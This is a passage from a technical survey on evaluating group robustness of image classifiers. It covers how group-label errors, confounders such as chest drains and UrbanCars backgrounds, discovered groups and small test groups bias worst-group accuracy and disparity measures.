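Errors in a grouping attribute put some images in the wrong group. Take two groups with the same target label, such as blond women ($A$) and blond men ($B$). Let $\varepsilon_A$ be the share of images recorded as $A$ that really belong to $B$, and $\varepsilon_B$ the share recorded as $B$ that really belong to $A$. If these errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the measured accuracies are

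$$\mathrm{Acc}_A^{\text{rec}} = (1-\varepsilon_A)\,\mathrm{Acc}_A + \varepsilon_A\,\mathrm{Acc}_B$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}_B^{\text{rec}} = (1-\varepsilon_B)\,\mathrm{Acc}_B + \varepsilon_B\,\mathrm{Acc}_A$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the measured gap:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_A^{\text{rec}} - \mathrm{Acc}_B^{\text{rec}} = (1-\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B)\,(\mathrm{Acc}_A - \mathrm{Acc}_B)$$

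Each measured accuracy is a blend of the two true ones, so the lower of the two can only stay the same or rise.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) studies what a fairness result on recorded groups guarantees for the true groups. The formula partly answers this, since a researcher who knows both error shares can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by $1-\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B$. If the shares are unknown, a small measured gap is weak evidence that the true gap is small.

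Attractiveness has no true value to compare with, but a second annotator can take its place. Suppose that a model's accuracy depends only on whether one annotator finds the person attractive. How large would the gap look with another annotator's labels? If both give the mark to a share $q$ of all images and disagree on a share $d$, then half of the disagreements go each way, and

$$\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B = \frac{d}{2q} + \frac{d}{2(1-q)} = \frac{d}{2q(1-q)}$$

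The table uses Wu and colleagues' disagreement rates for $d$ and the shares in CelebA's training images for $q$:

| Attribute | Disagreement ($d$) | Share with the mark ($q$) | A 10-point gap would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 2.3% | 41.9% | 9.5 points |
| Young | 16.9% | 77.9% | 5.1 points |
| Attractive | 37.7% | 51.4% | 2.5 points |

This estimate is rough, since Wu and colleagues' annotators may have applied the labels at a different rate from CelebA's labellers. The gap would also shrink less if the model responded to something both sets of annotators noticed, such as makeup. Still, having someone else label the images may largely remove a gap between people marked attractive and everyone else, but it should barely change a gap between women and men.

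### A 2% error among blond women

The sex labels are much more reliable, but even a low error rate can distort the results for a very small group. If the test set really contained 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men, and a labeller recorded 2% of the blond women as men, about 50 images of women would be added to the blond male group. They would make up 22% of its 230 images.

The next table shows the effect on Alavi's ERM model, if its true accuracy were 85.3% on blond women and 44.8% on blond men:

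| Blond women recorded as men | Women among the recorded "blond men" | Measured accuracy on "blond men" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 180 (0%) | 44.8% |
| 0.5% | 12 of 192 (6%) | 47.3% |
| 1% | 25 of 205 (12%) | 49.7% |
| 2% | 50 of 230 (22%) | 53.6% |
| 5% | 124 of 304 (41%) | 61.3% |

If labellers marked 2% of blond women as men, worst-group accuracy would rise by almost 9 points without any change to the model. The same error rate among blond men would have little effect, because it would move only about four images into a group of more than 2,400.

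The validation set has the same weakness. *ExMap* (2024) counts 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men in it, so mislabelling 2% of the women as men would add 57 women to the blond male group, which researchers often use to choose between models. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) shows that such errors also weaken training methods that rebalance the groups.

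An error rate of 2% is realistic. Wu and colleagues checked CelebA's Male column and found that the label was wrong for 21 of 500 images recorded as male and 1 of 563 recorded as not male. If these rates hold across the whole training set, about 3% of its images of women are recorded as male.

The effect on the blond men depends on which women the labellers got wrong. If the 3% applies equally to blond women, about 75 of the 180 "blond men" in the test set are really women. If the labels on blond men's images are wrong as often as those on other men's, only about 8 are. Correcting Alavi's 44.8% for these errors would give a true accuracy of about 16% in the first case and 43% in the second.

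The first case may be too pessimistic, because long blond hair probably makes a woman less likely to be mistaken for a man. The correction also assumes the model is as accurate on the misrecorded women as on other blond women. If the model also mistook them for men, it would probably miss their blond hair more often. One person could look through all 180 images in less than an hour, which would remove most of this uncertainty.

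### Protected and labeller-driven groups compared

| | Protected groups (sex and age) | Labeller-driven groups (attractiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of labels | High for sex, moderate for age | Low |
| Smallest training group | 1,387 blond men | 7,259 blond people not marked attractive |
| Ethical standing | Unequal error can be a recognised wrong | Unclear |
| Comparability | Across datasets, if definitions match | Mostly within CelebA |
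| A low score identifies | People whom the model serves badly | Images that particular labellers judged in a certain way |

The only clear advantage of labeller-driven groups is their size. The smallest attractiveness group has more than five times as many training images as the smallest sex group, so a few misplaced images matter much less. But this helps little when a second annotator would put over a third of the images in a different group.

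People may well suffer if a system works worse for those whom others find unattractive, but the Attractive column does not identify who those people are in general. It records the taste of CelebA's labellers, whose standards for women and men seem to differ. Reporting accuracy for "not attractive" people also repeats a judgement that the people in the photographs never agreed to. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly warn that classifying people by gender, race or age can reinforce harmful stereotypes.

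Results for CelebA's Attractive attribute are as easy to compare across studies as those for any other CelebA attribute, because every study uses the same labels. Comparing across datasets is harder because the two beauty datasets described earlier use different raters and different scales, one three-point and one five-point, so "not attractive" would mean something different in each. Few studies would provide a comparison anyway. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists gender, age and skin tone as CelebA's sensitive features, and cites attractiveness only as an example of a highly subjective attribute.

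A low score on a labeller-driven group is also harder to act on. Suppose a hair-colour model does worse on blond people who are not marked attractive. That group probably contains a larger share of men than the blond people who are. If 28% of blond men are marked attractive, the same share as for men overall, the group is about 14% male, compared with 2% of those marked attractive. With Alavi's accuracies for blond women and blond men, this difference in sex ratio would produce a gap of about 5 points even if attractiveness made no difference within either sex.

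Something other than the protected attribute, such as the chest drains in X-rays, can also cause low accuracy on a protected group. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such causes by comparing maps of the image regions that most affect a model's predictions. On CelebA, blond hair and wavy hair correlate similarly with the Male label, but the regions that matter for blond hair match those for Male more closely than the regions for wavy hair do. The maps show where the model gets its information, but not whether it uses colour, shape or texture there.

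A low score for women or older people is a reason to act before anyone knows the cause, because it shows who is worse off, whereas a low score for people not marked attractive is mainly a reason to investigate. The developer could start by comparing people of the same sex and age who are and are not marked attractive. If the gap disappears, the protected groups already cover the problem, but if it remains, makeup, styling and picture quality are worth checking next.

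## Confounding attributes as the basis for groups

A *confounding attribute* is a feature that a model may use for prediction although it should not bear on the label, such as the background in Waterbirds. Researchers can group images by such an attribute to test whether a model relies on it. If accuracy drops wherever the feature points to the wrong label, the model probably does. Attributes are categorised by why a researcher picks them, so one attribute can be in two categories. For example, CelebA's Male column records a protected attribute, but it is also the usual confounder for hair colour.

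### Hair texture in CelebA

Zhai and colleagues report that their ERM models misclassified about 20% of the test images of blond straight hair, a much higher rate than for the other three combinations of colour and texture. They offer this as evidence that hair texture might be a confounder.

Two of those three combinations consist of people who are not blond, and ERM rarely misclassifies them, whatever their hair texture. Only the comparison with blond wavy hair tests the effect of texture, and Zhai and colleagues give no exact error rate for that group. An error rate of 20% is also not unusual for blond people, since Alavi's ERM model misclassifies 17% of all blond test images. Zhai and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 53.9% for ERM, so the worst of the sixteen groups has an error rate of about 46%.

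In CelebA's training images, people with wavy hair are 1.4 times as likely to be blond as people with straight hair, even though texture has no bearing on whether hair counts as blond. A model that learned this correlation would call straight-haired people blond too rarely, which fits the errors. The shortcut would be weak compared with gender, since women are 12 times as likely to be blond as men.

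Sex could also explain the errors if many of the blond people with straight hair are men. At Alavi's error rates for blond women and blond men, 13% of this group would have to be men for its error rate to reach 20%. About half of the blond men in the training set would then have to be labeled as having straight hair, compared with only 21% of all images. So sex probably isn't the whole explanation, although this estimate uses error rates from a different model.

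Alternatively, hair texture may change how colour looks in a photograph, because light falls differently on straight and wavy hair. This might make straight blond hair harder to recognise. Separating these explanations would require pictures that differ only in hair texture, and CelebA has none.

### UrbanCars: two confounders at once

UrbanCars, a dataset from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), gives researchers this kind of control. The task is to classify cars as urban (such as sedans) or country (such as pickup trucks). Each image is a composite of a car, an urban or country background, and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

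Each class has 4,000 training images, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, so a rare label cannot explain a low score. These are the expected numbers of images per class:

| | Background matches the car | Background does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Object matches the car | 3,610 | 190 |
| Object does not match | 190 | 10 |

Crossing the label with both confounders, the background and the object, gives eight groups. A researcher who knew only about the background would use four. Balancing those four would make the background useless for prediction, but the object would still match the car in 95% of the images in each group. A model that relied only on the object would then be 95% accurate on all four groups, so group DRO would have no less accurate group to upweight. With eight groups, the same model would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

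*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports this problem in practice. Methods that reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on the other. Delzer and Bender, like many researchers, consider only one confounder at a time, though they acknowledge that several can be active at once.

The layers also let researchers test a shortcut without groups. *Inference Dynamics* compares pairs of UrbanCars images with the same car and object but different backgrounds, so any change in the prediction must come from the background. Comparing group accuracies is less direct because the groups contain different cars.

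### Vision-language models on CelebA and UrbanCars

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public vision-language models on both datasets. The models match each picture with written descriptions. For UrbanCars, these descriptions named types of car, such as "sedan" or "jeep", because "urban" and "country" could also describe the background.

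They compared worst-group accuracy on the four CelebA groups and the eight UrbanCars groups with ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition. In the rank correlations below, 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the last two rows, they compared models that differed only in size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
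|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better | 25 of 26 | 10 of 26 | 12 of 26 |

Larger models recognise objects better, but they are not reliably better on the worst group. The drop of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that increasing model size reduces accuracy, because the larger model did better about half the time and the changes varied widely. With a different set of descriptions, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy rose to 0.19, which is still low.

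Sarridis and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of confounders: none that they control on ImageNet, one on CelebA and two on UrbanCars. The three datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is not conclusive. Their breakdown within UrbanCars is better evidence, since the task stays the same:

| UrbanCars images | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
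|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models tend to do better when the surroundings suggest the right answer, but they improve much less when the object suggests the wrong one. Four groups based on the background alone would have hidden this difference by mixing images with matching and conflicting objects.

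The choice of training data seems to matter more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of captioned pictures, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but the two sets of models also differ in design. When they compared models that differed only in training data, those trained on filtered and larger datasets still tended to do better.

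None of these models was trained on UrbanCars, so any link they make between trucks and the countryside comes from pictures on the web. A model can also score low simply because it calls most cars trucks, which would hurt its accuracy on all four urban groups, whatever the background or object. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

### The chest-drain case

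Researchers know the confounders in UrbanCars because they deliberately built them into the dataset. A confounder in medical images can go unnoticed for years, and its effects can be mistaken for a difference between the sexes.

Chest X-ray classifiers have repeatedly shown different accuracy for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. An earlier study had ruled out breast shadows, one suspected anatomical cause. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng et al., 2024) found a better explanation in chest drains, the tubes used as standard treatment. The drains are visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to recognise patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated.

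Their models were more confident that a patient had a collapsed lung when the image showed a drain, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had the condition. Drains were also distributed differently between men and women. These are the shares of patients with a drain in a labelled sample of 972 CheXpert images:

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50.5% | 23.0% |
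| Women | 50.2% | 14.7% |

A drain is a more reliable sign of a collapsed lung in women than in men, because a smaller share of women without the condition have one. Given these shares, a model that detected only drains would have an AUROC of 0.68 for women and 0.64 for men, even without using the patient's sex.

Olesen and colleagues then tested the explanation. On test images with the natural distribution of drains, the models' AUROC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). When they made drains equally common in men and women, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

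This is good evidence that drains cause much, but not necessarily all, of the gap. A small difference could remain undetected, and the patients also differed in their other illnesses. Non-experts provided some of the drain labels, and another study found a significantly different share of drains in the other dataset that Olesen and colleagues used.

### Training on the gap or on its cause

Alloula and colleagues tested whether giving one sex more weight in training helps when a model does worse on that sex but something other than sex causes the gap. They recreated the structure of the chest-drain case with three binary variables: the label $Y$, a confounder $A$, and an attribute $S$ that shows a gap but doesn't cause it.

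| Dataset | Label ($Y$) | Confounder ($A$) | Attribute with the gap ($S$) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour | 60,000 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mentions gender | Mentions religion | 8,900 |

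In all four training sets, as in the pacemaker example, the confounder matches the label in 95% of examples with one value of $S$ and 80% of those with the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of the three variables are equally common, so the confounder does not help predict the label.

Models trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) learned the shortcut. On CheXpert, ERM was 89.8% accurate on validation images that had the same correlations as the training data, but only 65.9% accurate on the balanced test images.

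Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models using ERM and four methods meant to reduce bias, each with many different groupings. The table covers group DRO and resampling, which draws equally often from each group. It gives the accuracy on the worse of the two values of $S$ and the gap between the two accuracies, averaged over the four datasets. Scoring used the same groups regardless of which groups were used in training.

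| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| $S$ | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| $S$ × label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Confounder | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| Confounder × label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Confounder × $S$ × label | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Training on the groups that showed the gap worked no better than training on random groups. Training on the confounder and the label, without using $S$, raised the lower accuracy by more than 7 points and halved the gap.

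The improvement is much larger than the variation between runs, which is about 2 points. The apparent harm from grouping by $S$ is only 1.1 points, so these averages do not establish it. Alloula and colleagues found that grouping by $S$ made overall performance worse in 10 of the 16 individual experiments. The result for the gap also depends heavily on MNIST, where ERM's gap was 19.4 points. On CelebA and CivilComments, ERM's gap was less than one point, which left little room for improvement.

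Grouping by the confounder alone did not help either, which further supports crossing it with the label. In this design, each value of the confounder already accounts for half of the training data, so sampling equally from both changes nothing. The model needs more examples where the confounder and the label disagree, and only groups defined by both can identify them.

### Measuring what a grouping can fix

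Alloula and colleagues attribute these results to how closely each grouping can make the training data resemble the balanced test data. Giving a group more weight makes all its examples count for more, but it can't change the mix of examples inside the group.

Let $p_j$ be the share of the reweighted training data in combination $j$ of the three variables. The distance from the balanced data, where each share is 1/8, is

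$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical. (Alloula and colleagues write the two distributions in the opposite order, but this is the formula that reproduces their numbers.)

The next table gives the shares for one label value after making the groups equally large. The other label value has the same shares.

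| Examples | Original data | Balanced by $S$ | Balanced by confounder × label | Balanced by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value of $S$, confounder matches the label | 23.75% | 23.75% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| First value of $S$, confounder conflicts | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Second value of $S$, confounder matches the label | 20.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Second value of $S$, confounder conflicts | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
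| Divergence ($D$) | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

Balancing by $S$ changes nothing because its two values are already equally common. Group DRO can weight these two groups unequally, but no weighting brings the divergence below 0.527.

Balancing by confounder and label raises the share of conflicting examples from 12.5% to 50%. However, the confounder still matches the label in 73% of examples with the first value of $S$ and 36% of those with the second. Adding $S$ to the groups removes this imbalance, which may explain why doing so gave slightly better results in the experiments.

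Across the datasets, lower divergence was associated with better performance on the test data, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. These correlations are less precise than they sound, because nearly all the groupings have a divergence close to 0.527, 0.113 or 0. They mostly reflect whether a grouping combines the confounder with the label. Calculating the divergence also requires knowing the confounder and the test distribution, which developers rarely do.

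### Noisy group labels in training

Groups based on a known confounder can be useful even when the confounder is labelled imperfectly. Alloula and colleagues scrambled between 1% and 50% of the confounder-and-label group assignments but kept the target labels correct. Performance began to fall when the noise exceeded 10%. At 50% noise, accuracy had fallen to 74.1%, still above ERM's 70.5%.

This may be because resampling can still reduce the divergence from 0.527 to 0.189 when half the group labels are scrambled. It can do so because the groups meant for conflicting examples still contain a much higher proportion of them than the data as a whole. Another of the four methods, which trains a separate final classifier for each group, was more sensitive to noise.

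Label noise does more damage in scoring than in training, as the example of blond women recorded as men showed. A developer can therefore use rough labels for the training images and focus on checking the test labels.

### What a gap does and does not show

A performance gap between two groups may not be caused by the attribute that defines them. Alloula and colleagues recommend looking for the cause before choosing groups for training, but they do not suggest leaving groups that show a gap out of evaluation.

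Olesen and colleagues' test is a good way to check whether a suspected confounder explains the gap between two groups. It involves making the confounder equally common in both groups and seeing whether the gap disappears. The test requires confounder labels only for the test images and no retraining.

Alloula and colleagues studied only spurious correlations, and they list other causes that might behave differently. A disease may look different in women and men, annotators may label the two sexes differently, or one group may have too few training examples. Giving a group more weight may well be the right remedy if the only problem is that it has too few examples.

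### Groups that algorithms discover

When the confounder is unknown, an algorithm can search for the affected examples. Most such methods use the fact that a model relying on a shortcut makes mistakes where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, for example, the misclassified waterbirds are mostly those on land.

The neural classification tree of Garg and colleagues applies this idea repeatedly:

1. Train a network to predict the class.
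2. Within each class, send the examples it gets right to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch.
3. Train the network to predict the branch as well as the class.
4. Repeat, stopping when the estimated accuracy of the worst branch drops.

Their theory gives the share of minority examples among the first round's mistakes. Suppose the shortcut matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the training data, and the network's prediction follows the shortcut except in a share $\epsilon$ of cases. Then

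$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority examples are 5% of the data but 72% of the mistakes.

The method did nearly as well as group DRO without using group labels for training or model selection. The table also includes GEORGE and ExMap, which don't need group labels either. GEORGE clusters a network's internal features, and ExMap clusters maps of the image regions that influenced the network's predictions.

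| Method | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA worst group | CelebA average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Neural classification tree | 88.0% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 90.7% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

The tree had the lowest average accuracy on CelebA, more than 7 points below ERM. It also did not improve worst-group accuracy on a digit task where the digit 8 was rare in training, scoring 93.7% compared with 93.9% for ERM.

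On CelebA, 73% of blond men ended up in the hard blond branch, but most of the people in that branch may still be women. About 26% of blond women were outside the easy blond branch, and there are many more blond women than blond men. If most of that 26% were in the hard blond branch, they would outnumber the men there by about five to one. Garg and colleagues warn of this problem when group sizes are very unequal. They also expect the method to fail if the minority's features are easy to learn, because the network would then make few mistakes on the minority.

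*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) finds minority images without relying on early mistakes, by testing whether a small change to an image changes the network's prediction. Once a network has fitted all its training images, it makes no mistakes on them that could reveal the minority. But it has learned the minority images individually instead of by a shared rule, so a small change is more likely to change its prediction for them. Rebalancing the training data with the images found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

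How well discovery works depends on how quickly a network learns the confounder. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) built two versions of a scene dataset. In one, each class came with a single kind of object, such as golf balls, which networks learn quickly. In the other, each class came with three kinds, such as basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls, which take longer to learn.

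With the quickly learned confounder, three methods that infer groups had an average worst-group accuracy of 64.7%, almost the same as the 65.0% for three methods that used true group labels. With the slowly learned one, the averages were 61.3% for inferred groups and 67.7% for true labels. The network had already begun to use the correct features by the time its mistakes were used to infer groups, so the inference methods assigned more minority examples to the majority.

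Like *ProME*, many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose the final model, and this can make a large difference. For JTT, one of the methods in the CivilComments comparison, Luo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 81.1% with group labels in the validation set and 40.6%, about the same as ERM, without them. Joshi and colleagues likewise tuned every method on labelled validation groups, so their results show how well the methods can do when those labels are available.

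Discovered groups are also hard to use for scoring. A branch built from a model's mistakes will have low accuracy for that model by construction, and another model would produce different branches. All the scores above use known groups such as blond men, so they measure whether an algorithm can recover a confounder that researchers had already identified. They are weaker evidence that it would find an unknown confounder.

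Subgroup discovery can instead suggest which attributes to label. Olesen and colleagues clustered X-rays by the features their classifier used, then looked at the clusters where it performed best and worst. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they noticed heart monitor cables. They labelled 100 images from each cluster. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the images from the worst cluster but only 10% of those from the best. Labelling the test images for cables and combining that label with the diagnosis would give four named groups that stay the same for every model. This works only if people can see the confounder, and Olesen and colleagues warn that some may not be visible.

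## The number and size of groups as a source of error

Each group's accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test images, no matter how a researcher defines the groups. A classifier that correctly classifies 80% of all blond men might score 77% on one sample of 180 and 83% on another. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several such estimates, so it is likely to be below that group's true accuracy by chance.

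### Why the minimum is too low on average

Let $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ be the true accuracy on group $g$, meaning the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, and let $\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_g$ be the measured accuracy. Let $w$ be the group with the lowest true accuracy. The lowest measured accuracy can't be higher than the one measured on $w$, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_g\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_w\big] \;=\; \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$$

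The two sides are equal only if $w$ always has the lowest measured accuracy. Whenever another group scores lower, the minimum falls below $w$'s measured accuracy, and it can never rise above that accuracy to offset the drop.

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy $p$ of 80% on every one of $K$ groups, and each group has $n$ independent test images. The expected minimum is roughly

$$p - c_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

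The square root is the standard error of one group's accuracy, which is 3.0 points for 180 images. The constant $c_K$ grows slowly with the number of groups: it is 1.03 for 4 groups, 1.77 for 16 and 2.39 for 72. These are the expected minimums for three group sizes, using the binomial distribution:

| Test images per group | 4 groups | 16 groups | 72 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 74% | 69% | 65% |
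| 180 | 77% | 75% | 73% |
| 720 | 78% | 77% | 76% |

The true worst-group accuracy is 80% in every cell. Dividing the same test set into more groups lowers the expected minimum both because there are more groups and because each group is smaller. With 720 images, going from 4 groups of 180 to 16 groups of 45 lowers it from 77% to 69%, even though the classifier is equally accurate on every group. This may explain part of the drop that *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports on CivilComments with 72 groups instead of 16.

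Overlap between groups reduces the bias. If two equally large groups share half their images, the chance errors in their accuracies have a correlation of 0.5. If every pair among 16 groups of 180 shared half its images, the expected minimum would be about 76% rather than the 75% expected without overlap. If all 16 groups were identical, there would be only one estimate and no bias.

The bias also nearly disappears when one group is clearly the worst. Alavi's ERM model correctly classifies 44.8% of blond men and at least 85% of every other CelebA group, so chance is very unlikely to change which group comes last. The bias is larger for a method that makes accuracy more equal across groups. With 16 groups of 180 images each, a model with 60% true accuracy on one group and 95% on the rest would have a measured worst-group accuracy of 60% on average, while a model with 80% on every group would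 average 75%. The measured improvement would be 15 points instead of the true 20.

### How precisely CelebA measures blond men

*ExMap* and *HSFM* (2026), a paper on a training method for this kind of benchmark, both report 180 blond men in CelebA's test set. The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 180 images at 80% accuracy, that is ±5.8 points.

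This simple interval, called a Wald interval, works badly for small groups. If a model gets ten out of ten images right, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In simulations of clinical models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found substantial errors in the coverage of Wald intervals for small groups, with closer agreement from about 200 examples. Bissoto and colleagues instead use Wilson intervals for their X-ray groups:

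$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ten out of ten, this gives 72% to 100%. The next table applies the formula to Alavi's accuracies on CelebA, treating each average over three runs as the accuracy of a single model.

| Group | Test images | ERM | 95% interval | Group DRO | 95% interval |
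|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 96.2% | 95.8–96.6% | 92.2% | 91.7–92.7% |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 99.4% | 99.2–99.6% | 93.1% | 92.5–93.7% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 85.3% | 83.9–86.6% | 93.2% | 92.1–94.1% |
| Blond men | 180 | 44.8% | 37.7–52.1% | 88.3% | 82.8–92.2% |

The benchmark's main result therefore comes from its least precise estimate. The difference between ERM and group DRO is far too large to be due to chance, but many papers compare methods that differ by two or three points, which corresponds to four or five images of blond men.

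Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume 180 independent images. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, so the 180 images presumably show far fewer than 180 men. A model that misses a man's blond hair in one picture is likely to miss it in another. If the images showed 36 men five times each, and results on the same man had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for ERM would be about ±12.6 points instead of ±7.3.

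Treating repeated measurements of the same person as independent can change a conclusion. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, analysed 4,282 speech recordings by 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence (p < 0.001) that race and gender together affected speech-recognition errors in a way their separate effects did not explain. When they averaged the errors across each speaker's recordings, they no longer found this evidence, although the separate effects of race and gender remained significant.

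### Training seeds and test images

Zhai and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 53.94% ± 2.02 for ERM on CelebA. They trained the model ten times with different random seeds, and the ± 2.02 is a 95% interval that describes how much the average would vary if they repeated the training. Every run used the same test images, so the interval does not include the uncertainty from testing on only 180 blond men.

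The CelebA results reported by Zhai and colleagues suggest that blond men were nearly always the worst of the sixteen groups. Ten runs on 180 images of blond men give 1,800 predictions, so the average accuracy on this group must be a multiple of 1/1,800. Of the 23 different worst-group figures they report, 20 fit this pattern (53.94% is 971/1,800), whereas only about four would fit by chance.

For a single model with 53.94% accuracy, the test-sampling error alone is about ±7.3 points, more than three times the reported interval. Averaging ten models reduces this error somewhat if they make different mistakes. The error would fall to about ±5.4 points if the mistakes of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, and it would barely shrink if all ten misclassified the same men.

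When two methods are tested on the same images, part of the sampling error cancels, because a difficult photograph is difficult for both. Zhai and colleagues report 66.44% for CVaR and 72.17% for their modified version of it, CVaR-DORO, a difference of about ten of the 180 men. If two single models with these accuracies disagreed on a fifth of the 180 images, the 95% interval for the difference would be ±6.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The 18-point improvement of CVaR-DORO over ERM is much less likely to be due to chance.

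Papers often report confidence intervals over random seeds. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), which introduced the GEORGE method, ran five trials on CelebA and calculated 95% intervals as 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of trials. Running more trials could make such an interval arbitrarily narrow without adding any images. With five trials, the multiplier should be 2.78 instead of 1.96, because five results give an unreliable estimate of the standard deviation.

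### Biased measures of disparity

Many summaries besides the minimum have this problem. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups, including the difference and ratio between the best and worst groups, and the variance. When they divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups of equal size, all six measures exaggerated the true disparity, and did so more as the number of groups grew.

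The number of groups can distort comparisons between attributes. A text classifier might seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands just because there are more languages, even if its true accuracy varied equally across both.

For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive the exact size of the bias. If $\mu_k$ is the true accuracy on group $k$, $Y_k$ the measured accuracy and $\sigma_k^2$ its sampling variance,

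$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

In one simulation, a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but sampling adds a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 points between groups. Subtracting an estimate of this sampling variance from the observed variance removes the bias.

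A researcher who wants an interval as well might use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. This fails because the observed accuracies are already too spread out, and resampling adds the same amount of noise again. In the example, the variance in the bootstrap samples averages about 0.0063, nearly twice the original bias. The "double-corrected" estimate of Lum and colleagues subtracts both layers of noise:

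$$\mathrm{Var}(Y^*) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}$$

where $Y_k^*$ is the accuracy on group $k$ in a bootstrap sample and $n_k$ is the group's size. The table shows how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations with 100 groups. It should be about 95% of the time.

| True accuracies | People per group | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
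|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 80% in every group | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
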